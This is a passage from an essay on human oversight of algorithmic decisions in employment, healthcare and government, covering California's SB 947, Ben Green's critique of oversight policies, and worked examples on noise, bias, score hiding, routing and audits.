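PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) reports that California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

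SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person has to corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily". The word might cover an employer who says the score was one factor among several, if the factors always lead to the same conclusion as the score. The employer could help settle this by measuring algorithmic sensitivity, but the law does not require it.

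The reviewer may corroborate the output with other evidence, such as witness interviews, or with the data the software used. Checking the same data can miss facts that other evidence would reveal. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software uses timecards to identify an employee as chronically absent, but his personnel file shows that he was on protected leave. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would see that he had been absent and might think she had confirmed the software's conclusion, much as the radiologists counted the same X-ray twice.

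Asking a reviewer to corroborate a decision may also encourage her to look for evidence that supports it. Someone who searches ten years of appraisals for evidence that an employee is unreliable will probably find some. An employer could test the software's conclusion more rigorously by giving the reviewer the file without the recommendation and asking what she would do.

SB 947 does not apply to hiring. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, including those in hiring, with duties that begin in January 2027. But a rejected applicant will not have the right under SB 947 to have a person corroborate the result.

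### Whether people can do the oversight

Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assumed, without evidence, that people could oversee algorithms well. He argues that people accept bad recommendations, override good ones and sometimes add biases of their own. If so, the oversight gives the public little protection. Yet the promise of a human in charge makes it easier for a government to adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker who failed to notice takes the blame, while the officials who bought the system escape it.

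Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also doubt that people and algorithms can be combined successfully. They argue that algorithms favour what is easy to quantify, so a person who works with one may give too little attention to moral considerations and unquantified facts. They do not think people are good at reviewing algorithmic output, and say they have yet to see a workable plan for combining the two.

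Plenty of evidence supports Green's view of reviewers. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed biased recommendations, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. But Allegheny County's hotline workers, who had much better information of their own than the judges did, reduced the harm from faulty scores. The evidence is therefore stronger for Green's demand that institutions test oversight than for a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

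The best reply to Green is that poor oversight may still be better than none. Suppose software wrongly rejects 50 out of 1,000 applicants for a benefit. Reviewers correct ten of those mistakes but make five new ones, leaving 45. If the agency would have used the software anyway, the oversight rule prevents five mistakes. But if the agency could introduce the software only by promising human oversight, and its staff used to make only 30 mistakes without the software, the rule has allowed 15 more.

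The dispute therefore depends on what institutions would have done without the rule. Green's argument is strongest for a controversial public system that needs political approval. It is weaker for an employer with 10,000 applications, which has a strong incentive to automate and needs no one's consent. Uber let software suspend drivers without waiting for the reassurance of a human reviewer. In such cases a legal duty at least gives regulators something to enforce, though companies may respond by hiring people who simply approve the software's decisions.

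### When less discretion is better

An institution should not preserve judgement that makes its decisions worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as summarised by Solove and Matsumi, argues that algorithms can remove "noise", or unwanted variability in judgements, and counteract some cognitive biases. If three insurance reviewers approve 60, 75 and 90 out of every 100 comparable requests, a patient's chances depend on which reviewer gets the file.

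The earlier comparison between a teacher and a grading formula left out noise. Suppose the teacher's grades also vary with her mood by a random amount n. She then does better than the formula only if

Var(s) > b² + Var(n)

The variance of her private information, Var(s), is still 0.09, and her squared bias, b², is still 0.04. If her mood has a standard deviation of 0.25 grade points, its variance is about 0.06. Her bias and noise then add up to about 0.10, which is more than 0.09, so the formula is more accurate than she is.

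The school could also have two equally well-informed teachers grade each pupil separately and take the average. This halves the variance due to mood, to about 0.03. Adding the bias brings the total error to 0.07, which is lower than the formula's 0.09. A second opinion reduces noise and keeps what the teachers know, but it takes twice the time and doesn't correct a bias they share.

Solove and Matsumi would object that a formula is consistent partly because it leaves out whatever is hard to measure. Variation between colleagues' decisions is harmful only if it does not reflect real differences between cases. An institution can test for this by giving several people the same files. If they disagree, the cause is noise or a difference in values. If they agree with one another but not with the formula, they may have noticed something it leaves out, or they may share a prejudice.

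Restricting discretion makes the most sense where staff have little information beyond the data and their exceptions have turned out badly, as with the hiring managers who overruled job tests. It would be riskier with Georgia State's advisers, who learned about students' health and plans by talking to them.

### What people see, and when

An institution can ask people to judge a case before they see the score, so that the score does not displace what they know. There is little evidence so far that this improves the final decision. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists' diagnoses were no better or worse when they assessed the case before seeing the AI's prediction. Recording the first judgement does let the institution see later where people changed their minds and whether the change helped. However, this approach would preserve a prejudiced first view as easily as an informed one.

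An independent first view becomes more valuable if the institution combines it with the score. Suppose the school sets each grade halfway between the formula's grade and that of the moody, generous teacher. Half of her private information goes to waste, but so does half of her bias and noise. The average loss, leaving aside what nobody knows, is

¼ × 0.09 + ¼ × (0.04 + 0.0625) = 0.048

which is about half the loss from either the formula or the teacher alone. The benefit would shrink if she learned how the school used her grades and began to exaggerate them.

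Under this arrangement, the teacher would only supply an input to the calculation, and no person would make the final decision. The school would therefore probably be making automated decisions under the ICO's draft criteria. This means an arrangement can fail a legal test of human involvement even though it uses human judgement well, and one that uses it badly may pass.

Hiding scores in some cases has better support. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, so a hospital could show only the confident predictions. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also supports withholding recommendations when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. Staff may learn that a missing score means a borderline case, which partly reveals what the hospital hid. Hiding a few scores at random, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, instead shows what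 people decide without help and gives them practice in doing so.

### Which cases people decide

Many institutions send people the cases where the software's predictions are least certain. Suppose software processes 1,000 cases. Of its 800 high-confidence predictions, 24 are wrong, and of the other 200, 50 would be wrong. If people decide those 200 cases and make 20 mistakes, total errors fall from 74 to 44. Sweden's breast screening trial shows that a related design can work well, although the software there also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

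The 24 confident mistakes remain. They are likely to include people like the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems, because the software's confidence score cannot reflect a fact it has no field for. People also don't always outperform the software on uncertain cases. An applicant may be hard to assess because nobody could predict how he would perform, and a recruiter's judgement would then add only noise. Routing keeps useful judgement if the institution has measured where its staff outperform the software and sends them those cases.

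Auditing a random sample of automatic decisions can find mistakes in cases where the system had high confidence. Suppose an employer automatically rejects 10,000 applicants, and recruiters read a random 200 of the applications without seeing the scores. If the recruiters would have interviewed 12 of those applicants, or 6 per cent, then allowing for chance, the employer has probably rejected between 350 and 1,000 people its recruiters would have interviewed. Reading 200 applications at two minutes each takes less than seven hours. Unlike appeals, a random sample can also include people who lack the strength or knowledge to complain.

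An audit helps few of the people already rejected, so it would not satisfy the ICO's test of human involvement. It is useful because it can change the rule for later applicants. Texas compared a random sample of its automated essay marks with human ones. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) says the ICO expects recruiters to test regularly for bias, including through monthly reviews. Neither example shows how often an audit leads to a better rule. A manager who learns that she is turning away good applicants may still decide that interviewing them costs too much.

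### Making overrides harder or safer

A limit on overrides makes people save them for the cases they think matter most. In the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, which gives some support for limits. But the better bail judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others, so a limit would have stopped good decisions as well as bad ones. Frankel's more flexible limit sets a minimum average score for the people a manager hires, but no trial has compared it with a strict cut-off.

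Requiring a reason for each override gives the institution something to check, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. This pressure to agree may be small when the reason is short, as it was for Kentucky's judges, but it might be large for a nurse with a full ward and a form that takes ten minutes. The employer can reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff accepted the recommendation. California's SB 947 reverses the usual burden by requiring employers to find support for following the software while letting them ignore it freely.

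There is a strong theoretical case for protecting staff from penalties for overriding recommendations, since in McLaughlin and Spiess's model such a penalty never improves decisions. Kentucky's judges also behaved as though a recommendation protected them from blame. However, nobody has run a field trial that removed only the blame. The laws offer limited help. Arizona requires the medical director to exercise independent judgement, but its law does not cover length-of-stay targets for coordinators, such as naviHealth's, who refer cases.

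Complete immunity would also protect a biased manager. An employer can avoid this by judging staff on how all their decisions turn out, whether or not they followed the software. A coordinator might be held accountable for patients who went home too early or stayed too long, but not for how far each stay differed from its predicted length. This is harder where refusals leave no outcome to observe.

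### A say over the metric

Frontline staff often know why a metric fails. A recruiter who keeps meeting good applicants with foreign qualifications could ask for a third answer besides "yes" and "no". Adding one would help every later applicant with such qualifications, including those whose files no person opens, and make some overrides unnecessary. The British survey of employees suggests that staff seldom have this influence.

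There is little direct evidence on whether staff influence improves metrics. Staff have their own interests, and teachers who helped design the measure of their teaching might leave out what they do badly. But the Stanford vaccine formula shows that the people who set the weights may overlook a group left out of the discussion. An institution could let staff propose changes and test each one on past cases before adopting it. Staff would then influence the rule through evidence, but would have no more say over the next unusual case.

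### Finding the judgement worth keeping

None of these designs can by itself separate useful judgement from bias and noise. Hiding scores, protecting staff and having people judge first preserve human judgement, whether good or bad, while limits and burdensome forms discourage good exceptions as well as bad ones. Routing and second opinions are more selective, provided the institution knows where its people judge well and whether their disagreements are noise.

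An institution could also give people more freedom once their overrides had proved successful. The bail records suggest that this is possible in principle, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted those in the second. But each judge had about 600 cases. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people an employer hires on the software's advice leave within a year, compared with 15 per cent of those a manager hires against it. The employer would need about 900 hires of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and hardly any manager hires that many people.

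An employer could instead pool all its managers' overrides and sort them by the reason given. If applicants hired despite a career gap stayed longer than average, and those hired because they "seemed a good fit" left early, the employer could allow the first kind of exception freely and ask for a second opinion on the other.
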